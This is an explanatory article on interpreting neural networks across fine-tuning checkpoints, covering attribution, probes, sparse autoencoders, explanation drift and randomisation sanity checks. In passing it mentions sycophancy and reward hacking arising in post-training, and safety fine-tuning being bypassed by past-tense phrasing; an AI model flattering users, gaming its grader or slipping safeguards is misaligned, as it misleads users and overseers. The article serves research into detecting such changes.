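# Interpreting a Neural Network During Fine-Tuning

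## Fine-tuning, checkpoints and the main kinds of explanation

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data, usually on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or style of behaviour. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network has learned and why it produces the outputs it does, but it is rarely applied during fine-tuning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static. But a fine-tuning run produces thousands of intermediate versions of the network, and a developer can save any of them and try to explain it.

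### What changes during fine-tuning

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers in those operations that training adjusts. A small network has millions of them, and a large one has hundreds of billions. Each layer of the network computes a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. Language models take their input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a separate list of activations for each token.

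The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a classifier it is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, which comes to 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.11 for nine tenths. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step then moves all parameters a little way downhill:

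$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss on a small batch of examples and $\eta$ for the step size. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training, and the base model is the network before the fine-tuning run. A developer might keep thirty checkpoints from a run of 30,000 steps.

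A language model usually goes through several kinds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example inputs paired with the outputs the developer wants. In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a program that runs the model's code or a reward model fitted to human comparisons, so preference training and reinforcement learning often overlap. Because the model generates its own training data during reinforcement learning, a recurring fault in its answers at one checkpoint ends up in the data used to train the next.

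Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Where a layer has a weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA uses $W_0 + BA$, with $B$ tall and thin and $A$ short and wide. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives example sizes of 4,096 for the large dimension and 8 for the small one. At those sizes, a square $W_0$ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and quality on par with or better than full fine-tuning on the four models tested. A LoRA checkpoint only needs to contain the added matrices, so hundreds of checkpoints take little storage.

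### Five kinds of explanation

Input attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest recipe multiplies the value of each input feature by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, by analogy with a linear model, where coefficient times value is exactly what the feature adds. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this fails on a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but all of the rise happens before $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat and the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for a change that it alone caused. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the straight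 line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that it is hard to tell whether an error comes from the model or the attribution method. A half-trained network makes this harder because it gets many things wrong.

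Rule extraction replaces a network with something a person can read, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a finite automaton, that gives nearly the same answers. Researchers were extracting rules from networks during training as early as 1991. Much of the early work concerned recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a summary of what they have read in their activations. If such a network has learned to accept strings with an even number of 1s, sorting its activations into groups may reveal two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", with each 1 switching the network from one to the other. This two-state machine is the extracted rule. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule and the network agree, whether or not their answer is correct, so agreement on 980 of 1,000 strings is a fidelity of 98 per cent.

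A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. To test whether a layer encodes sentiment, a researcher could collect its activations for a thousand labelled reviews, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) proposed probes for studying the dynamics inside a network, and reported that they can reveal problems that loss and error don't show. A related concept is a direction, a vector in activation space along which the network represents a concept or trait. Researchers usually compute a direction by subtracting the average activations for one kind of example from those for another. For example, if a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) when a model refuses a request and (1, 1) when it complies, the refusal direction would be (2, 0). An activation's projection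 onto that direction shows how strongly the model tends towards refusing. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, since later layers may never use it. A stronger test is to add the direction to the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Single neurons are often hard to read because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$, and training minimises

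$$\|h - W_{\text{dec}}\,z\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b)$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the feature strengths, so training drives most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually hold each dictionary vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) to length one. Otherwise training could shrink $z$ and stretch the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making the features sparser. For activations of 1,000 numbers, the dictionary might hold 8,000 features, with perhaps fifty active on a given token. If a feature is strong on legal contracts and inactive elsewhere, a person or a language model labels it "legal contracts". That label is a guess until someone tests it by turning the feature up or down and watching the output.

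A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. The standard example comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models, whose attention heads move information between token positions. Given the sequence A B C A B, a good model predicts C. An early head adds to each position information about the token just before it, so the position of C carries information about B. At the second B, a later head, called the induction head, uses this information to find the position after the first B and copies the token there, which is C. Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by activation patching, in which they replace its activations with those from a different input and measure how much the output changes. The circuits they find seldom explain a behaviour fully, and according to Barez and colleagues they usually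 account for 60 to 80 per cent of its variance.

### Why explanation usually comes last

There are practical reasons to wait until fine-tuning ends. Explaining thirty checkpoints can take thirty times as much compute as explaining one, and training an SAE or searching for a circuit takes a lot of compute even once. Customers and auditors mostly ask about the finished product. Many developers release only the final model, so outsiders can't examine earlier checkpoints. Training also produces loss and accuracy curves with almost no extra compute, and people can mistake a flat accuracy curve for a sign that little is still changing.

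Fine-tuned models that score almost the same on ordinary test examples can perform very differently on others. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. All runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On ordinary test examples, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of runs agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels on average. McCoy, Min and Linzen also used a test set designed to detect shortcuts, which rely on cues that predict the label in the training data but not in real use. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This fails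 when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent across the runs, where guessing would give 50.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work by Juneja and colleagues found that the parameters of the runs that used syntax and those of the runs that matched words lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Basins are regions of low loss separated by regions of higher loss.

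The experiment compared the end points of separate runs, so it does not show a single run changing the evidence it uses partway through. The runs also behaved fairly consistently on five of the test set's six main categories, with most of the variation in the sixth. Still, the experiment shows that accuracy is not enough to determine what evidence a model uses, and two checkpoints at 84 per cent could differ as much as two of the runs that McCoy and colleagues compared. The differences were exposed by a purpose-built test, which somebody could design only after suspecting the word-matching shortcut. Explaining checkpoints might reveal a shortcut nobody had thought to test for, though some methods give plausible explanations even of an untrained network. A fair comparison explains every checkpoint on the same fixed set of inputs, called reference inputs, so that differences in the explanations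 come from the model. Explanation drift is the amount by which those explanations change from one checkpoint to the next.

### Models as snapshots of a process

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme for the whole field based on this kind of concern. They describe models as snapshots of a process shaped by data, objectives, architecture and optimisation together. Research that looks only at the last snapshot can describe a behaviour, they argue, but cannot explain why it developed. They criticise a habit they call "fix it in post", after the film-maker's phrase for leaving mistakes to the editors. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "female" to users' prompts, which changed the pictures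 but left the bias in the model. They also cite safety fine-tuning, which users can get round by putting a request in the past tense, and which further fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken.

The clearest example of how a model's training history can help explain it involves neurons that respond to a single output class. These neurons once looked like promising units of explanation. Later work found that they harm performance, and a study of training then found that they were left over from its early phase. An analyst with only the finished network would have had little reason to suspect this origin.

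Biderman and colleagues judge progress by three abilities, each of which requires the one before it. Prediction means forecasting a property of the model before the run ends, and ideally before it starts. Scaling laws already predict loss from model size and computing budget, and there is some evidence that intermediate checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a model will finally memorise. Intervention means noticing that a run is developing a problem and correcting it during training, for instance by rebalancing the data as a bias emerges. Design means choosing the desired properties in advance and constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them, which is still a long way off. For example, nobody yet knows what proportion of women in the training data would make an image generator depict women in each profession at a chosen rate, and matching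 the proportion to the target does not work. The three abilities are only signs of understanding, since a curve fitted to past runs may predict well without explaining the result.

Many engineers would say the field needs no such theory, because large experiments, benchmarks and after-the-fact repairs keep producing better systems. Biderman and colleagues agree that this has worked but consider the success fragile, because without predictive theory developers cannot anticipate failures, and what works at one scale is a poor guide to what will work at the next. To sceptics who think networks are too complex, or training too random, for theory, they point out that thermodynamics and genetics deal well with random processes. Some researchers expect AI systems to do the science, whether or not people can follow it. Biderman and colleagues reply that this would speed up iteration on systems whose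 failures remain poorly understood. The objection from safety work is harder to dismiss, because companies are deploying models now and post-training fixes already reduce harm. Biderman and colleagues accept this, and argue only that a science of training should supplement those fixes.

The reply to the engineers relies heavily on scaling laws, but predicting pretraining loss is very different from predicting whether a fine-tuned model will flatter its users. The paper itself describes progress as uneven, with research on memorisation well ahead of research on fairness. The research programme has one strong precedent, and most of its examples come from pretraining.

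The programme also covers fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues say their criticism of "fix it in post" is not an objection to post-training in general, because post-training is itself a training process. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grader) arise mainly during post-training. Fine-tuning is also a convenient place to try out the programme because the run is short compared with pretraining, the developer usually has all the data, and the base model provides a fixed point for comparison.

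## Which explanations can be computed at which point in training

An explanation $E(\theta, x)$ is calculated from a network's parameters $\theta$ and an input $x$, so training doesn't have to be finished. A program that computes integrated gradients for a final model will also run on the checkpoint from step 500, or on a network with random weights, and give every word a score. Methods differ in what else they need, which determines how early a developer can get the result. Comparing explanations from different checkpoints is harder, because they can differ for reasons unrelated to what the network learned in between.

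| What the method needs | Examples | Earliest result | What can distort a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only weights and inputs | Gradient times input, integrated gradients, activation patching | Any step | Changes of scale; explaining a different output |
| A tool fitted to activations or outputs | Probes, SAEs, extracted rules | Any step, after fitting | A frozen tool goes out of date; a refitted tool changes by itself |
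| Several checkpoints | Explanation drift, onset of a feature, influence of training examples | When the later checkpoints exist | Spacing of the checkpoints |
| The final model | Overlap with the final circuit, thresholds based on the whole run | After the run | Hindsight |

### Direct calculations

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and activation patching use only the network's forward and backward passes, so a developer can run them at any step, even without saving a checkpoint. If the two words of an input score 1 and 3 at one step and 2 and 6 later, the network has become more sensitive overall, but the second word still has three quarters of the total. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) removes such changes of scale by dividing the absolute value of each score by the sum of the absolute values for the whole input. However, a word then keeps the same score if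 it switches from counting for a label to counting against it.

The choice of output to explain also matters. If the network classifies a review as negative at one checkpoint and positive at the next, explaining its current prediction at each checkpoint gives attributions for two different outputs. Dhayalkar avoids this by explaining the output for the correct label at every epoch.

### Frozen and refitted explainers

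A developer has to fit probes, SAEs and extracted rules to a network's activations or outputs before using them. To follow a whole run, the developer can either fit one at a single checkpoint, usually the base model, and apply it unchanged to the others (a frozen explainer), or fit a new one at every checkpoint (a refitted explainer).

A frozen explainer can fail even when the network still has the information. Suppose the base model represents sentiment along the direction (1, 0) in a layer with two activations. If fine-tuning turns this direction by 30 degrees, a probe that still measures along (1, 0) detects only cos 30° ≈ 0.87 of the distance between positive and negative reviews. After a 90-degree turn, it detects none of it. Barez and colleagues describe this as a general problem for research on training, and warn that methods for comparing two models can misclassify a rotated feature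 as new.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares frozen and refitted probes on the same run, in which a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to write code by reinforcement learning. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting words and then asked for the task belonging to one name. A probe fitted to the base model and then frozen identified the right task 86.4 per cent of the time at first and 71.4 per cent by the end. The accuracy of refitted probes fell from 86.4 to 79.2 per cent. About half of the frozen probe's loss therefore came from using an old probe on a changed network. The rest may have occurred because the network lost information or began storing it in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that the comparison doesn't separate the effects of rotation from those of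 lost information.

Frozen probes can deteriorate much faster than this. In Dingeto's (2026) *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, they fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Dingeto then ran the same inputs through the old and new checkpoints and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset) between the two sets of activations. This restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, so the information was still in the activations. The map needs no labels, which makes it easier to refit than a probe. Rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probes had lost, and full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along 16 to 64 directions.

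Yet some frozen probes still work after very heavy fine-tuning. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The test prompts used the same alarming words in both classes, as in "How can I kill a Python process?". Tsatsos then applied the probes, unchanged, to two successors of each base model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of a stronger one. The direction separating the two classes had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, changed by no more than 0.027. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the two classes can move closer together without lowering it. The classes also stayed further apart than the rotation implied. In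 the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation between the classes, whereas rotation alone would have left 82 to 86 per cent.

Part of the difference may be that harmfulness is a broad distinction that much of a prompt bears on, while Dingeto's probes were for specific content. Some of the stability may also come from the probes responding to alarming language, which a network could easily keep representing through any amount of fine-tuning. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. The type of training doesn't reliably predict whether a probe will keep working either. Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning had hardly changed the activations of the available models, but the probe in Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment lost 15 points during reinforcement learning. A developer who relies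 on a frozen probe therefore has to keep testing it on labelled examples.

Refitting avoids outdated explainers, but a refitted explainer can differ from the old one even when the model hasn't changed. This problem is worst for SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared only 30 per cent of their features. Someone who fitted one SAE before fine-tuning and another afterwards could therefore conclude that most of the model's features were new, even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

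SAE features reappear more reliably in some settings. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. The features that rarely reappeared tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions. Together, though, these features covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, which suggests that each SAE divides up the same region differently. It is therefore safer to compare whole regions across checkpoints, or only the features that reappear reliably, than to match every feature individually.

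Fitting the explainer twice at the same checkpoint with different random seeds shows how much its explanations can differ even when the network hasn't changed. One can avoid independent fits by starting each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE or by training a single SAE on activations from both checkpoints. The remaining option, a frozen SAE, has worked well on some fine-tuned models and badly on others.

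Extracted rules can also be either kept fixed or refitted as training proceeds. If a rule set from epoch 1 has a fidelity of 98 per cent at epoch 1 and 80 per cent at epoch 3, the network has changed its answers on many inputs. A rule set refitted at epoch 3 may show what the network does instead, though the new rules also depend on which examples the extraction algorithm used.

### Methods that need a series of checkpoints, or the last one

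Measuring explanation drift requires two checkpoints, and finding when a change began requires several. Barez and colleagues describe research that recorded the loss on each of a million words or word pieces at every checkpoint of five pretraining runs. Some of these losses rose or fell suddenly at the same point in each run, though the average loss over all text can look smooth. Methods that estimate which training examples influenced an answer can also add up evidence from successive checkpoints. A developer can compute most of these measures during the run, with a delay, by comparing each new checkpoint with earlier ones.

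To fork a run, a researcher continues training several times from the same checkpoint, changing one thing each time, such as the order of the data, and compares the resulting models. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, continuations from early checkpoints could end in different basins of the loss landscape, whereas continuations from later ones tended to end in the same basin. Forking can therefore show roughly when a run's outcome became settled, but it requires extra training.

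Other measures can be computed only once the final model exists. Suppose the final circuit for a task has 20 connections, 8 of which were already in the circuit at step 1,000. The overlap is 40 per cent, but nobody could have calculated it at step 1,000. It also leaves out connections that mattered at step 1,000 and later disappeared. Many of the measures that researchers use to follow a mechanism as it forms have this limitation because, as Barez and colleagues note, they usually come from an analysis of the finished mechanism. A developer could reuse such a measure during the next run if that run develops the same mechanism. It may not, since the hundred BERT runs that McCoy and colleagues compared generalised very differently despite sharing their data and pretrained weights.

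A measure can depend on the end of the run without this being obvious. Dhayalkar defines a "reasoning stabilization point", after which a classifier's attributions have supposedly settled. Let $D_t$ be the explanation drift between epochs $t-1$ and $t$. The stabilization point is the first epoch $t$ for which

$$\frac{D_t + D_{t+1}}{2} \le \mathrm{median}(D_2, \dots, D_T)$$

where $T$ is the last epoch. The median includes drift from epochs that haven't happened yet, so the formula can't tell a developer when to stop.

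A further problem is that Dhayalkar's five epochs give only four drift values. If drift falls at every epoch, their median is the average of the middle two, $(D_3 + D_4)/2$. Epoch 3 then meets the condition exactly and epoch 2 always fails it, whatever the model or data. Dhayalkar reports a stabilization point of epoch 3 in every run, but steadily falling drift alone would produce that result, so the agreement between runs is weak evidence that attributions settle at a particular time. A threshold fixed in advance, perhaps from earlier runs, would avoid both problems.

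### Explaining a change in behaviour

Putting two explanations side by side doesn't show why a model's behaviour changed. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose to make the change itself the thing to be explained. Their framework starts with a measure $B$ of some behaviour. A behavioural shift has occurred between successive versions of a model if

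$$|B(M_t) - B(M_{t-1})| > \varepsilon_B$$

where $\varepsilon_B$ is a threshold chosen for the application. An ordinary explainer takes one model, while a comparative explainer takes the model before the shift, the model after it and the intervention that came between them. The intervention is usually training, but it can also be a new instruction in the prompt.

They illustrate this with an imaginary model that gives medical advice. It tells users with urgent symptoms to seek immediate help in 85 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning on medical facts raises this to 90 per cent, and a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20 per cent. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the second change counts as a shift. Integrated gradients on the last version alone might give the word "mild" a high score, but "mild" may have had the same score before the shift. Subtracting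 the scores of the version before the shift could show that "mild" has gained influence and "chest pain" has lost it.

When the versions are checkpoints from a single run, the result depends on how often the developer saves them. If the same 70-point fall were spread evenly over ten checkpoints, each drop would be 7 points and none would cross the threshold. It is safer to also compare each checkpoint with the base model, or to use the statistical methods Ciaperoni and colleagues mention for finding a break in a whole series.

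The framework sets out ten desiderata. The measurements must be aligned. The explanation should locate the change in a particular part of the model, identify differences that accompany the shift in behaviour, and still hold when someone rewords the prompts or repeats the training. It should be specific to the intervention, testable by experiment and useful for correcting the model. It should also identify when the change began, let others trace each claim to its data and settings, and distinguish correlation from causation in language its audience can follow.

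Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires explaining the same outputs for the same prompts with the same settings, and using one set of features or probes for both versions. Any fine-tuning changes activations, so researchers also need a placebo, a model given equivalent training without the ingredient suspected of changing the behaviour. A difference that also appears in the placebo can't explain the change. To test for causation, researchers transplant activations between the two versions and check whether the behaviour transfers too. Finding when the change began requires intermediate checkpoints. Placebos and onset have no direct equivalent when there is only one model to explain.

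Ciaperoni and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a half-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 on harmful medical advice. They gave the model 93 prompts about urgent cases and searched its answers for phrases that recommend urgent care. The share of answers containing such a phrase fell from 29.0 per cent in the original model to 10.8 per cent after fine-tuning. For a placebo model, trained with the same LoRA settings on correct medical advice, the share was 36.6 per cent, which was not significantly different from the original.

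On one example prompt, integrated gradients gave the word "headache" the highest score in the harmful model. The word whose score had risen most from the original model was "mild", and repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds gave the same result. In a similar comparison with an SAE trained on both models, eight of the twenty features that changed most had become weaker. None of those eight was among the harmful model's twenty strongest features, so someone who looked only at that model's strongest features would have missed them.

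The activations of the two models differed most at layer 22 of 24. When Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced the harmful model's activations there with those of the original, the urgent-care rate rose to 22.6 per cent, undoing about two thirds of the fall. The same replacement at layer 3 didn't help. Putting the harmful model's layer-22 activations into the original model lowered the original's rate from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent.

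These tests show that the difference between the models passes through layer 22, but not that it arises there. Only two layers come after it, so the replacement brings in the results of nearly all the original model's computation. Choosing the layer also took a good deal of human judgement. In three larger models, the biggest difference was at the last layer, where a replacement would trivially reproduce the original answers. A second similarity measure pointed to a middle layer in two of these models, but in one of them the researchers had to use a neighbouring layer because replacements at the first choice garbled some answers. For the third model, they used the third-to-last layer again.

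The placebo was useful in an experiment that used only the models' answers. Adding "but it's probably something serious" to each prompt made the original Llama-3.1-8B recommend urgent care more often, but had little effect on a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice. A placebo fine-tuned on creative writing showed no significant response either, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was indistinguishable from zero, so the results give no evidence that the bad advice itself caused the weaker response.

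Ciaperoni and colleagues did not analyse intermediate checkpoints, so they can't say at which step the harmful advice began, or whether the change at layer 22 came before it. This is the most useful information for a developer deciding whether to stop a run.

### Cost, storage and the gaps between checkpoints

Attributions for a modest set of reference inputs add little to the cost of training. Dhayalkar fine-tuned small classifiers on SST-2, a collection of about 67,000 sentences from film reviews, and explained 500 reference inputs after each of five epochs. Training takes one forward and backward pass per sentence per epoch, or 335,000 in total. Gradient times input needs one pass per reference input at each epoch, and integrated gradients with 50 steps along the path needs 50:

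$$\frac{500 \times 5}{67{,}000 \times 5} \approx 0.7\%, \qquad \frac{500 \times 5 \times 50}{67{,}000 \times 5} \approx 37\%$$

The overhead in full fine-tuning would be lower than 37 per cent, at roughly 25, because training also computes gradients for the weights. These take about a third of the work of a training pass, and attribution doesn't need them.

Explaining the network more often quickly increases the amount of computation. With Dhayalkar's batches of 128 sentences, the whole run takes about 2,600 training steps. Explaining the 500 inputs every 100 steps with gradient times input would add about 4 per cent to the number of passes. Integrated gradients would take nearly twice as many passes as the training itself, so a developer would probably have to use fewer reference inputs or fewer steps along the path.

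Storage can be a tighter limit for large models. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so thirty full checkpoints need 420 gigabytes. Resuming training exactly also requires the optimiser's state, the running averages that set the size of each update, which can take up several times as much space as the weights. Computing explanations during the run and keeping only the results takes far less space. At one number per token, 500 inputs of up to 128 tokens produce at most 64,000 numbers per checkpoint, or about a quarter of a megabyte. But without the checkpoints, the developer can't later apply a method that nobody thought of during the run, or use any method that starts from the final model.

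Some changes will happen between checkpoints, however many a developer keeps. Barez and colleagues describe language models in which induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of pretraining, with only a small bump in the loss. Someone who saved those models every 10 billion tokens would have one checkpoint without induction heads and one with them, but no record of how they formed. Temporary changes are even easier to miss. If a shortcut word's share of the attribution rises from 10 to 60 per cent and falls back to 10 before the next save, the measured drift may be close to zero. Dhayalkar's first drift value compares epochs 1 and 2, so it leaves out the first 500 or so steps, when accuracy usually rises fastest.

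Saving checkpoints more often at the start of training helps. With saves at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, twelve checkpoints reach step 2,048. This leaves wide gaps later, but a developer who has kept the optimiser's state and the order of the data can rerun training from the last checkpoint before a change, saving every few steps.

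## Testing an explanation against an untrained or unchanged network

Explanation methods produce output even for a network with random weights, so a plausible explanation of an early checkpoint is weak evidence that the network had learned anything by then. Researchers can check by running the same method on a null model, a network that has not learned the thing in question. If the two explanations are much the same, they probably reflect the input or the method rather than learning.

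### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are attributions for images, drawn as heat maps. In their parameter-randomisation test, they replaced the weights in a trained network's layer nearest the output with random numbers and computed the map again. They then randomised the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights remained, measuring at each stage how closely the new map resembled the original. In another version, they randomised a single layer each time and kept the learned weights in all the others. If a method depends on what the network has learned, its maps should change a great deal.

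Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark relevant regions. Guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures by setting negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, but it failed the test. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without a trained model.

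With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the maps for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input (or by its difference from a baseline), so the input's shape remains visible whatever the gradient is. The maps also remained similar when compared by the rank correlation of the scores' absolute values. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Dhayalkar's measure of explanation drift uses absolute values, so it discards the signs, which responded most clearly to the weights in these tests, although Dhayalkar worked with text and not images.

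Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. An analyst looking only at the integrated-gradients maps could have mistaken them for legitimate ones.

### Faults in the test

A random network can produce a map similar to a trained network's even when the explanation method is sound. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a correct map for the trained network will highlight the digit, and so may a map for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for the trained network would differ from the map for a random one. They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso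 and a baboon, and fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier to name the one from a particular group of classes. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso on the fine-tuned network, but highlighted both photographs on the same network before fine-tuning and on a random network. Guided backpropagation can evidently respond to learning after all, though the evidence consists of example maps.

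The test also rewards noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images are. For two maps $A$ and $B$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor very small, so a method that outputs noise gets an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them to pass. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of the image and compared the effect on the output with the attribution scores, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient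 times input and integrated gradients.

Randomising only the upper layers may also leave much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, and a faithful explanation should still give the grass a low score. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, Binder and colleagues found that the outputs before and after they randomised a layer were still clearly correlated. Neighbouring checkpoints in a fine-tuning run usually differ far less than a network and its partly randomised copy, so similar explanations for them may be correct.

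Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other repair abandons the similarity measure and asks whether the map becomes more disordered when the whole network is random:

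$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the map from the trained network and $\hat e$ is the map from the random one. The quantity $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of a map's scores, which is highest when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. A rise in entropy from 2.0 to 2.5 gives $q = 0.25$, and a faithful method should give a positive $q$.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten attribution methods in this way. None was consistently best across the networks and data sets, and no method's maps became as disordered as random scores. The test is useful for detecting methods that ignore the weights, but it ranks the others poorly.

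### SAEs on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

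| Version | Weights after the embeddings | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Learned |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Random, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | The model's own random starting weights | The model's own random starting values |
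| Noise control | Learned | Fresh noise every time a token appears |

For each version, they trained SAEs at a range of layers on 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, with 32 features active per token. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then read passages that activated a feature and wrote a label for it. To test the label, the researchers gave Llama passages with some tokens marked and asked it to decide, from the label alone, where the marks were correct. They tested 100 features per SAE and summarised the results as an AUC.

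In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the noise control scored near chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were often similar too. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text or moderately changing the dictionary size did not change the pattern. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

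The choice of random network also affected the comparison. The re-randomised versions, which keep the scale of the trained weights, resembled the trained model more than the step-0 checkpoint did. A developer who used only step 0 as a null model might therefore think learning caused a difference that comes only from larger weights.

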